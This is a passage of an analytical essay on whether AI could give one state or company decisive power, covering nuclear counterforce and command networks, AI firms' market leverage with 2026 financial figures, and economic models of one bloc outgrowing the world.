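AI seems better suited to finding mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry many of Russia's and China's missiles. The task resembles the target recognition that armies already use, and China shows its launchers in public parades, which provide pictures for training a model.

But the trucks keep moving. If a launcher was last seen t hours ago and can travel at v kilometres an hour in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of πv²t². At 40 km/h, that is about 1,260 square kilometres after half an hour. If AI cut the delay to three minutes, the area would shrink to about 13 square kilometres. But if a missile takes ten minutes to arrive, the launcher can move anywhere within about 140 square kilometres in that time, so the missile could miss unless the attacker can redirect it in flight. Horowitz similarly argues that the launcher will have moved by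 the time an attacker has passed on its location and fired.

The same formula explains why cheap countermeasures work. A launcher that drives twice as fast can hide in an area four times as large. Its owner can also put nets over roads, park it in tunnels and under bridges, or build decoy trucks. None of this requires good AI. An essay from the Modern War Institute suggests that a country with good AI could also use it to insert fake images into an enemy's satellite feeds, or to steer underwater drones that imitate missile submarines.

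Silos can't be hidden, and they are much more vulnerable than they used to be. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better accuracy and sensors were making arsenals easier to destroy. According to the Belfer Center summary, an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If hits are independent, two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 intact in 1985 and about two in 2017.

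Those silos might be empty when the warheads arrived, because their owner could launch its missiles on warning of the attack. Lieber and Press also thought that the most powerful countries could still protect their arsenals, while weaker countries with small arsenals would struggle to. If AI does make a disarming strike possible, North Korea will probably be vulnerable to one long before Russia is.

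### Command networks

An attacker could try to stop the order to fire nuclear weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted cyberattack the most plausible way to do this, though he thinks it would mainly give the attacker time for other attacks. The American network for nuclear command and communication has more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers in Russia, China and the United States are at least 700 metres underground.

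Killing a country's leaders or cutting off their communications may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead. An attacker can't practise on the real command networks, because a test could look like the start of a war. Even a partly successful attack could be dangerous. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that several countries' nuclear doctrines now demand so much of their command networks that less damage than before could push them to escalate.

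### How much retaliation is too much

A strike that destroyed 90% of a 300-weapon arsenal would leave 30 weapons, and one that destroyed 95% would leave 15. Most academic theorists think retaliation with either number would be devastating enough to deter an attack, so the improvement would make little difference. American policy has long followed another approach, damage limitation, in which losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could make American threats more credible even if a perfect strike remained impossible.

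Winter-Levy, who described both views to 80,000 Hours, says the amount of damage a country would accept is a political question. The academic view seems right about a leader considering starting a war in peacetime. It is less reassuring about a leader in a crisis who believes the enemy is about to launch anyway. Striking first and facing 15 weapons instead of 300 might then look like the least bad option. If the enemy expects this, it has a reason to launch sooner.

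An attacker also has to consider the countries it didn't attack. The Irregular Warfare Center describes a three-way competition in which the United States, Russia and China are all bringing AI into their nuclear systems. Even if an American strike disarmed Russia, China would still have its arsenal and a strong reason to put its forces on high alert.

### The danger before anything works

Governments that expect to become vulnerable may change their nuclear forces, whether or not they are right. Winter-Levy and Lalwani list likely responses: more warheads, more and faster mobile launchers, fewer steps before a counterattack, and permission for launcher crews to fire without orders from above. Another possible response, according to Goldstein and Salib, is a "dead hand" system that launches automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the launch. North Korea has already said it would launch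 automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

All of these make a disarming strike harder, but many also make an accident more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that looser launch procedures raised the yearly chance of a mistaken launch from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The chance of at least one over a decade would rise from about 1% to about 5%. A country could loosen its procedures and take on this risk even if the American system it feared never worked.

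Horowitz expects the risk to depend on how confident states are in their second-strike forces. A confident state has little reason to hand important decisions to unreliable AI. North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted, because they have more reason to fear losing their arsenals. He thinks the most dangerous period comes early, when people trust a new system more than they should. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it an error. An officer who had heard for years that the system was better than any human might have believed the warning.

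There are also reasons for restraint. Horowitz points out that armed forces want weapons they can rely on and control, and that faster detection could give leaders more time to think. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that widespread deception could discourage a first strike, because an attacker could never be sure that its targets were real. The United States and China have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that the nuclear powers have not agreed what that means in practice or how to enforce it.

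A treaty could in principle limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power that armies use for research. Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign one that helped only the follower. The follower might then try to slow the leader's AI projects, which could itself lead to war.

### What would favour either side

The price of finished weapons is the most useful thing to watch. Pimpale's case would look much stronger if one country's interceptors and satellites became ten times cheaper while its rivals' missiles did not. It would look weak if AI took over most of the design work but prices fell only by half or two-thirds, or if they fell about equally everywhere. Outsiders could also learn from an interceptor test against many missiles at once, with decoys the defence had never seen, but they would learn very little from a success against one missile on a known path.

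The best test for submarines would be an exercise between allies in which one navy tried to follow another's quietest submarine across the open ocean for several weeks, while the submarine's crew did everything it could to escape. Repeated success against several submarines at once would suggest that they had become a less reliable deterrent. The navies would probably keep the results secret, but they might act on them. A country that learned its submarines were easy to find would have good reason to keep them closer to home or move warheads elsewhere, though a false alarm could prompt the same changes.

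Winter-Levy warns that some progress would be almost invisible. Rivals would notice thousands of new interceptors in orbit and have time to respond, but they might not notice if an intelligence agency used a better model to find launchers in satellite images it already had. A lack of public evidence is therefore a fairly good sign that nobody has built Pimpale's missile defence, but a much weaker sign that mobile launchers are still safe.

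## How AI products give companies power

Nuclear weapons can keep an army out of a country, but they don't keep out software. An AI company with no weapons at all can still gain power over the firms and governments that buy its products. A successful product can bring a company four things, which don't always come together:

| What a product can bring | Leverage over a firm | Leverage over a government | What removes it |
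| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | The company can outbid the firm for chips and engineers. | It can pay for lobbying, lawsuits and research that a ministry can't match. | Falling sales or rising costs |
| Market power (setting prices) | It can take a share of the firm's profits by charging more. | It can charge public agencies more. | Rivals with models that are good enough |
| Dependence (customers who can't leave) | The firm accepts worse terms because leaving would cost more. | Officials hesitate to punish a supplier they need. | A substitute that the customer has already tested |
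| The option to withhold | A firm that the company refuses has to compete with weaker tools. | An agency has to negotiate for a capability it wants. | Another supplier, or a law that compels supply |

### Revenue

The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before listing its shares. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026) gives the yearly and half-year results, and *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) adds a nine-month total from an updated prospectus. US rules require a prospectus's annual accounts to be audited, but not its figures for part of a year.

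OpenAI is still private, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* says the company plans to delay its listing until 2027. The latest estimate of its revenue, in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), comes from unnamed sources.

| Company and period | Revenue | Status of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts, which need an audit |
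| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, which need an audit |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | Part-year figure, which needs no audit |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Part-year figure, which needs no audit |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | nearly $70 billion a year | Press report of recent sales scaled up to a year |

Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is a rate of about $67 billion a year, so the two companies are probably about the same size. The US federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, about a hundred times as much as either company takes in.

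A company also has to cover its costs before it can spend revenue on anything else. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.9 billion, or 55% of its revenue, and it made an operating loss of $693 million. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a profit of $1.6 billion, excluding the shares Anthropic gave employees and some charitable gifts. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares rose in value along with the company. The half-year profit of $1.6 billion is less than the $2.3 billion the Pentagon wants for Maven and a companion system in 2027.

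Investors have so far given Anthropic far more money than customers have. The company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares in November. Those two sums add up to more than five times its total revenue from 2023 to September 2026. Investors are paying for sales they expect later, and they can change their minds quickly. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that shareholders were talking of a $2 trillion valuation in August but only around $1.5 trillion by October, after growth slowed. The valuation returned to about $2 trillion on the first day of trading.

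### Market power and falling prices

A company has market power if it can charge more than competition would normally allow. In the standard economic model, a company that maximises its profit sets a price P such that

(P − c)/P = 1/e

where c is the cost of serving one more request and e is the percentage of sales the company would lose by raising its price 1%. If it would lose 2% of its sales, half the price can be a margin over that cost. If it would lose 10%, only a tenth can be. How much an AI company can charge therefore depends on how easily its customers can switch.

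Switching looks fairly easy at present. According to the investment research firm Morningstar, the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. Moonshot, a Chinese company, charges half as much for its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

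Developers could still have market power while prices fall, because their costs have fallen too. Morningstar also holds performance fixed, so its figure mostly tracks the price of older abilities. Customers still pay extra for the best models. At Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to many different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic received almost two-thirds of the spending. If both figures cover the same period, customers paid Anthropic roughly twice as much or more per unit of text as they paid other developers on average.

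That premium depends on having one of the best models, and no company has kept the lead for long. Anthropic's revenue grew 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims of a summer lull. If he is right, a few months with a weaker product were enough to slow growth. Revenue still grew very fast, so customers were mostly adding work more slowly rather than leaving.

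The cost of computing keeps most newcomers out. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which is more than six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, and TechCentral.ie explains that the $417 billion figure nearly doubles if it includes planned and cancellable contracts. Google, Meta and SpaceX can make commitments this large, but few startups could.

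High fixed costs can also push prices down. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while the company owes much of its infrastructure spending however much they use. If it had idle chips, it would have reason to accept almost any price above the cost of running them. So capital costs may limit the market to a handful of companies without letting any of them charge much. A lasting chip shortage would change this, because no company would have spare chips to serve the others' customers.

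### Who gets the money

Much of what customers pay for AI goes to the suppliers of computing. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the industry into infrastructure, models and applications. It finds that chip companies have already earned substantial revenues, while the path to profit for models and applications is still unclear. One of the main uncertainties it identifies is how much of the market will go to cheap AI that is "good enough".

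Suppliers can also have power over model developers. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, rent it computing, resell its models and compete with it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could favour their own AI in pricing, placement or access to computing. Anthropic also depends on chips from TSMC in Taiwan, and the chipmaker Nvidia relies on critical minerals from China. The Council on Foreign Relations article *AI's Economic Winners* argues that a country that controls one irreplaceable input could have considerable leverage, even if it otherwise gains little from AI.

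### Dependence

A customer is dependent on an AI supplier when switching is so expensive that it stays even after a better offer appears. This differs from the market power a company gets from having a better model, which lets it charge a premium but can disappear as soon as a rival improves. If switching would cost a bank $5 million in rewritten software, retraining and delays, the supplier can overcharge it by almost $5 million without making it worthwhile for the bank to leave.

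A survey suggests that such customers already exist. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a Zapier poll of 500 American executives. 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off the service tomorrow, and 27% relied on AI suppliers for nearly all their operations. These are executives' guesses, and Zapier sells software that connects different companies' tools, so it benefits if customers worry about relying on a single supplier.

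A real interruption in the summer of 2026 gives better evidence. Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models, and according to Jan Karstens, an executive at the software company Avantra, the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. He said that teams that had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. Dependence is therefore partly a customer's choice, since a firm can pay in advance to keep a second supplier ready. (The order also showed that a government can control access to a model without owning it.)

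Anthropic's accounts also contain some signs that customers depend on its products. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September. This is strong evidence that they wanted the product, but weaker evidence that they couldn't leave. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over a year. For a company with $10 billion in sales, that is one dollar in every 100,000. Some of these firms have surely built important work around Claude, but others may only be trying it.

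Customers can also have leverage over AI companies. Two of Anthropic's customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, and either could have hurt the company by leaving. By September 2026 no customer provided more than 10%, so Anthropic depended less on any single customer.

CNAS is more concerned about how dependence could affect governments. If one AI provider became "too big to fail", officials might be unable to let it collapse or to impose rules that could ruin it. A provider with enormous debts might gain this leverage even while losing money. CNAS also warns that a country whose companies won a large share of the world market could use other countries' dependence to put economic pressure on them. That is easier to imagine after the summer shutdown, when an order about foreigners cut off paying customers with very little warning.

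### Refusing a customer: OpenAI and Cursor

In August 2026 OpenAI tried to withhold its models from a large customer. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November and not supply it with future models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, citing a contract that Twitter had broken after Musk bought the company and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

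OpenAI could do this because the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. But when the deadline came, OpenAI extended Cursor's access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says it received stronger protections in return around the use of its models and their outputs.

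Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), so outsiders can't tell who gave up more. The threat may have won OpenAI the protections it wanted, but OpenAI may also have needed the sales. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays two unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch: that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares, and that SpaceX hoped OpenAI would rent space in its data centres.

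The threat was limited from the start. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, and Cursor also offered other companies' models. If OpenAI kept to its August statement, Cursor's standard service lacked Astra for about three months, from the model's release in September until December. That is slightly less than the four months by which open models trail closed ones. The best model in 2026 was also not far ahead of the second best, which limited the harm a refusal could do.

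To refuse customers, a company also has to know who they are. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules. Applied to nine months of revenue, that would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion from customers the company would have refused if it had identified them in time.

### More code, but not many more products

Much of an AI company's leverage depends on its product being valuable to customers, and heavy use is only a rough guide to value. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study of software by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

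At the top of that range, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or about 2.2 times as much coding per release. Some of the extra code may have gone into better or larger releases, and some projects may not have finished yet. But a release also needs somebody to decide what is worth building, check the code and fix what breaks, and AI has probably sped up these steps less. Developers also have to attract users once a program is finished.

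An AI company that charges by usage gets paid whether or not that usage leads to a product. Its revenue can therefore far exceed its customers' gains for a while. If the gains don't follow, customers have good reason to cut back, and the company has little leverage over customers who can do without its service.

Most businesses are still in the early stages of adopting AI. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). In a late 2025 European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms, cited by CFR, 27% did not use AI yet and only 7% used it significantly. The firms most often named a lack of AI skills as the main obstacle to wider use.

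### Keeping the best model

A laboratory could also stop selling its best model altogether and use it to compete with its former customers, much as the Omegas do in Tegmark's story. CNAS lists internal use as one of four markets for AI, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. Developers already compete with some of their customers. OpenAI, for example, supplies Cursor while selling its own coding tool, Codex.

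A laboratory that kept its model for its own use would prevent rivals from distilling it and would also capture the value that customers now get beyond what they pay. If a drug company pays $1 million for AI and gains $20 million from it, the developer receives only a twentieth of the benefit.

But the laboratory would have to become a drug company to get the other $19 million, with trials, licences, factories and doctors who trust it. The results from software suggest that a better model wouldn't supply most of these quickly. The laboratory would have the best chance in fields where AI does nearly all the work and customers can switch in minutes, such as simple software or translation, but imitators can catch up quickly in those fields too.

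If Anthropic stopped selling new models, about $4.5 billion a month in revenue would soon be at risk, or $18 billion over a four-month lead. According to its accounts, customers paid it about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter, and more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. The loss would probably be smaller at first, because some customers would settle for older models. But customers who moved to a rival might not come back after the four months.

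A laboratory that stopped selling its AI would still have most of its computing bills. It could use the spare chips for its own projects, but those projects would have to earn more than customers had been paying for the same chips. It would also lose what it learns from customers, who give models tasks every day that the developer would never have thought of, and whose complaints show where the models fail. Investors who bought shares in a fast-growing seller of AI might not fund the next data centre.

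So a company with a short lead and large bills would probably do better to sell a model than to keep it and compete with ordinary businesses. Keeping it for AI research could make more sense. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. If a month of research with an unreleased model produced a much better successor, the chips could be worth more to the company for research than customers would pay to use them. The company could still cover its bills by selling its second-best model, and customers might not know that a better one existed. CNAS therefore wants developers to disclose certain severe risks to the government, particularly those from models they use only internally.

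## Whether one economy could outgrow the rest

AI products have so far given companies leverage over particular customers. A country could gain much more leverage if AI made its economy grow so fast that everyone else produced only a tiny share of the world's output. It could become dominant this way without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson, a researcher at a small institute called Forethought, explores the idea in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he says he holds his conclusions lightly.

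### Why growth might keep speeding up

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grew at the same rate, it would still be about eight times the size in a century.

A rich country can use its output to build more factories but not to manufacture more workers. AGI and capable robots would remove that limit. Output could buy chips and robots, whose labour would produce more output. Some of that output would also go into research, so each generation of machines would be better than the last. Davidson expects this to lead to superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

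His equation for an economy's output after t years is:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output, and the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60, everyone else together has 40, and k is 1/1200 a year. The leader initially grows at 5% a year and the others at 3.3%.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
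| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19.8 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

In the model, the leader's output becomes infinite in year 20. Shortages of energy and materials would slow actual growth before then, so the equation can describe only the years before those limits matter.

The others reach the leader's starting output of 60 in year 10, so they follow the same curve ten years later. As in Bostrom's example of accelerating AI, the leader's advantage in size grows rapidly even though its lead in time stays constant. Davidson makes the same point with today's growth rates. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3%, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, that 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large.

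### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson then raises four objections to his own argument. The first is that countries trade, so the economy that matters for growth is the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to grow without trade, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

So a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 73%. The same rise would take China from about 20% to 67%. AI might not repeat Britain's rise, which took four centuries.

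A bloc of countries could start with more than half of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5%. Losing any one member, such as Canada with its 2%, would put the bloc below half.

A second difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. An advanced chip depends on machines, materials and skills from many countries. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover everything the Dutch company ASML knows about making chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share, because output would fall everywhere by the same proportion. It could also decouple gradually to avoid the worst of the loss, or threaten to stop trading to get better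 terms.

The assumption that everyone loses equally matters a lot. If the leader fell from 60 to 20 while the others fell from 40 to 20, the lead would be gone.

Davidson also expects the loss to be short, because growth would already be very fast. His equation supports this only late in the process. If the leader's output fell from 6,000 to 2,000 just before year 20, it would recover in about five months, but a fall from 60 to 20 at the start would take 40 years to recover from. A country that wanted to break with its trading partners would therefore do best to wait until growth was extremely fast, and its partners would have until then to make other arrangements.

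### Whether others could keep up by copying

Davidson finds the third objection, diffusion, the hardest to answer. Followers can copy technology that the leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. Even an announcement can help a follower. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing.

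Ordinary business would spread the technology too. AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. An American company with superintelligent AI could make a lot of money by telling workers in German factories how to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany, where they could build more. To keep its lead, Washington would have to ban many such deals, even though each would make Americans richer.

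In the comments on Davidson's post, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that copying would be too slow. If AI made the leader's economy progress 100 times faster than normal, and human engineers elsewhere needed a year to take apart one of its products and reproduce it, the product would by then be out of date by a century of progress at the normal pace. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would replace the employees a foreign agency might recruit. Kokotajlo thought that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

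Davidson answered that the engineers would also have AI. If it made them 50 times faster, they would finish in about a week, and the copy would be only two years out of date by the old measure. Kokotajlo doubted that AI six months behind would be anywhere near that good during an intelligence explosion (a burst of very rapid recursive self-improvement). Davidson granted that six months could then be an enormous gap. But he thought the followers might buy the leader's AI, or catch up after the burst ended, while the much slower expansion of industry was still under way.

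The two mainly disagree about whether other countries could get nearly equal AI while growth was accelerating. As of late 2026 they can, because developers sell their best public models abroad and open models trail them by only a few months. That supports Davidson for now, but a government or a company could stop the sales.

The last objection is that people might refuse to form a bloc because they foresee that some of them could later be outgrown in the same way. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from splitting off. His reply is more convincing for one country than for a bloc like the one above, which would lose its majority if Canada left.

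Davidson concludes that to outgrow the rest, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output, a willingness to accept losses, and a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks an American-led bloc trying to exclude authoritarian states is most likely to try this, perhaps by extending export controls on chips. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try.

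### Making the lead permanent

Even then the dominance might not last, because others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology and stopped growing. Davidson suggests that resources in space could prevent them from catching up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% or more of the energy in the solar system, leaving no comparable source for a follower with equally good technology.

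Claiming new resources could make an existing lead permanent, but it could create a lead only if the first country to arrive could take a much larger share of them than its share of world output. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, particularly if others realised what was at stake. Davidson does not settle whether the first to arrive could take more, or how anybody would enforce a claim.

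Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, which he calls unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that monopolised advanced AI for nine months, and started with $1 trillion of robots and factories, would overtake the rest if its capital doubled every month ($1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion). But Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, which would give the company $1.7 trillion after nine months. He has since come to think the company's chances are somewhat better, because AI might have advanced well beyond AGI by the time the race began.

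### RAND's simulations

RAND's term "decisive economic advantage" comes from a model of competition between a leading bloc and a following one. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tracks how far apart they are in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware they have to run it. Three feedback loops can widen the gap:

- In an intelligence explosion, the leader's AI improves itself faster than the follower's does.
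- In a "development flywheel", wider use produces experience that improves the AI, which makes it worth using more widely.
- With a "hardware moat", the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it run more AI and earn still more.

Other forces, such as copying, shrink the gap. When hardware is plentiful, investment responds quickly and there is no intelligence explosion, the flywheel wins if

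βρ > λₓλ_z

Here β is how strongly use improves the AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI increases use. The two λ terms are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would change on their own. In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps would shrink at 20% a year, so the right-hand side is (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.81 and the lead grows. If both are 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead fades.

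Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma simulated 4,000 combinations over 20 years each, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The threshold for extreme dominance was a hundredfold gap in income. To open a gap that large in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

Between 39% and 62% of runs reached the threshold, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. Of the 2,024 runs that reached it, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. The other 82 reached it by accumulation alone, 80 of them through the hardware moat. Sytsma's summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

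The two blocs converged in about a fifth of all runs. In the rest they diverged, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

The shares in these results depend on which values Sytsma chose to try, so they shouldn't be read as roughly a 50% chance of economic dominance. The most important parameter, λₓ, is positive if a lead in AI quality reinforces itself and negative if it fades. Sytsma drew it from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start.

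About 78% of those runs (1,942 of 2,500) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5.5% of the others (82 of 1,500). Someone who accepted all of Sytsma's other ranges but gave an intelligence explosion only a 10% chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13% (0.1 × 78% + 0.9 × 5.5%).

The upper limit of 0.50 is largely a guess. Sytsma reached it by assuming that half of all progress in AI software matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after others copy it. If only an eighth remained, the limit would be about 0.26, and Sytsma would be assuming an intelligence explosion in fewer than half of the runs.

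The model also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, and it leaves out alliances, most trade, and AI that doesn't do what its owner wants. Its more useful result is that one economy could outgrow the rest without an intelligence explosion. A follower with equally good AI could still fall behind if the leader kept reinvesting its profits in hardware, although this was rare in the simulations.

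Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The most effective response was to slow the leader's AI research and restrict its hardware. A strong version of that policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Acting before the gap reached five to one raised the success rate in runs with an intelligence explosion to about 25%.

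In practice, a follower might find it hard to restrict the leader's hardware. The policy resembles today's export controls on chips, which the country leading in AI imposes on its rivals. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such restrictions only if it or its friends supplied something the leader couldn't make.

### The economists' case for slower growth

Most economists who have estimated AI's effect on output expect something much smaller. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) collects their figures. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by 0.9% to 1.6% after ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7% worldwide. The highest ten-year estimate for the United States is 45%, which would add only about 3.8 percentage points to growth each year. If the United States alone gained that 45%, its share of world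 output would rise from 25% to about 33%, well short of the majority it would need to pull away.

These estimates all assume that AI can only partly replace human labour. In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson assumed that machines could do every human task and calculated growth of 45% a year. So most of the disagreement is about whether some essential work will still need people. Acemoglu's figures are low partly because he expects AI to struggle with tasks that depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), allowing for such tasks lowers his upper estimate of the ten-year productivity gain from 0.66% to 0.53%.

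A few such tasks can hold back a whole economy. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call them "weak links" and describe output as

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount done of each task, and σ is less than 1 because no task can fully make up for another. Take ten equally important tasks and set σ at 0.5. If AI could do five of them without limit, total output would double. If it could do nine, output would rise tenfold and stop there. (Workers freed from the automated tasks could move to the remaining one, which would raise these limits.) Growth becomes explosive only when AI can do the tenth task too.

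When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The paper is a draft, and they warn that the numbers may change. They also had to ask ChatGPT to estimate which tasks past technology had automated, a measurement they call "heroic".

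AI research may have weak links of its own, which is directly relevant to Sytsma's λₓ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how growth slows if the set of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too gradually, because those tasks come to dominate the cost of research. It also finds that developers have to keep making models cheaper to run as well as smarter, because otherwise the number of automated researchers stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds shortages of data and of computing power for experiments as possible limits.

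*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats fast growth as more plausible, arguing that hard tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. It estimates that progress could be ten times faster within about 18 months if AI took over all AI research and no other bottleneck appeared. It also notes that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as long experiments, would limit progress.

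Physical investment is slow. Sytsma cites building times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. The Council of Economic Advisers points out that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. Robots that build factories would shorten these delays, but ordinary factories would have to make the first of these robots.

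Bottlenecks slow both the leader and its followers, so they don't close a gap by themselves, but they give followers more time to copy. They can also shift power to whoever controls them. If chipmaking machines were the bottleneck, ASML could bargain for a large part of the leader's gains, or wait a few months and deal with the runner-up.

### Adoption rather than invention

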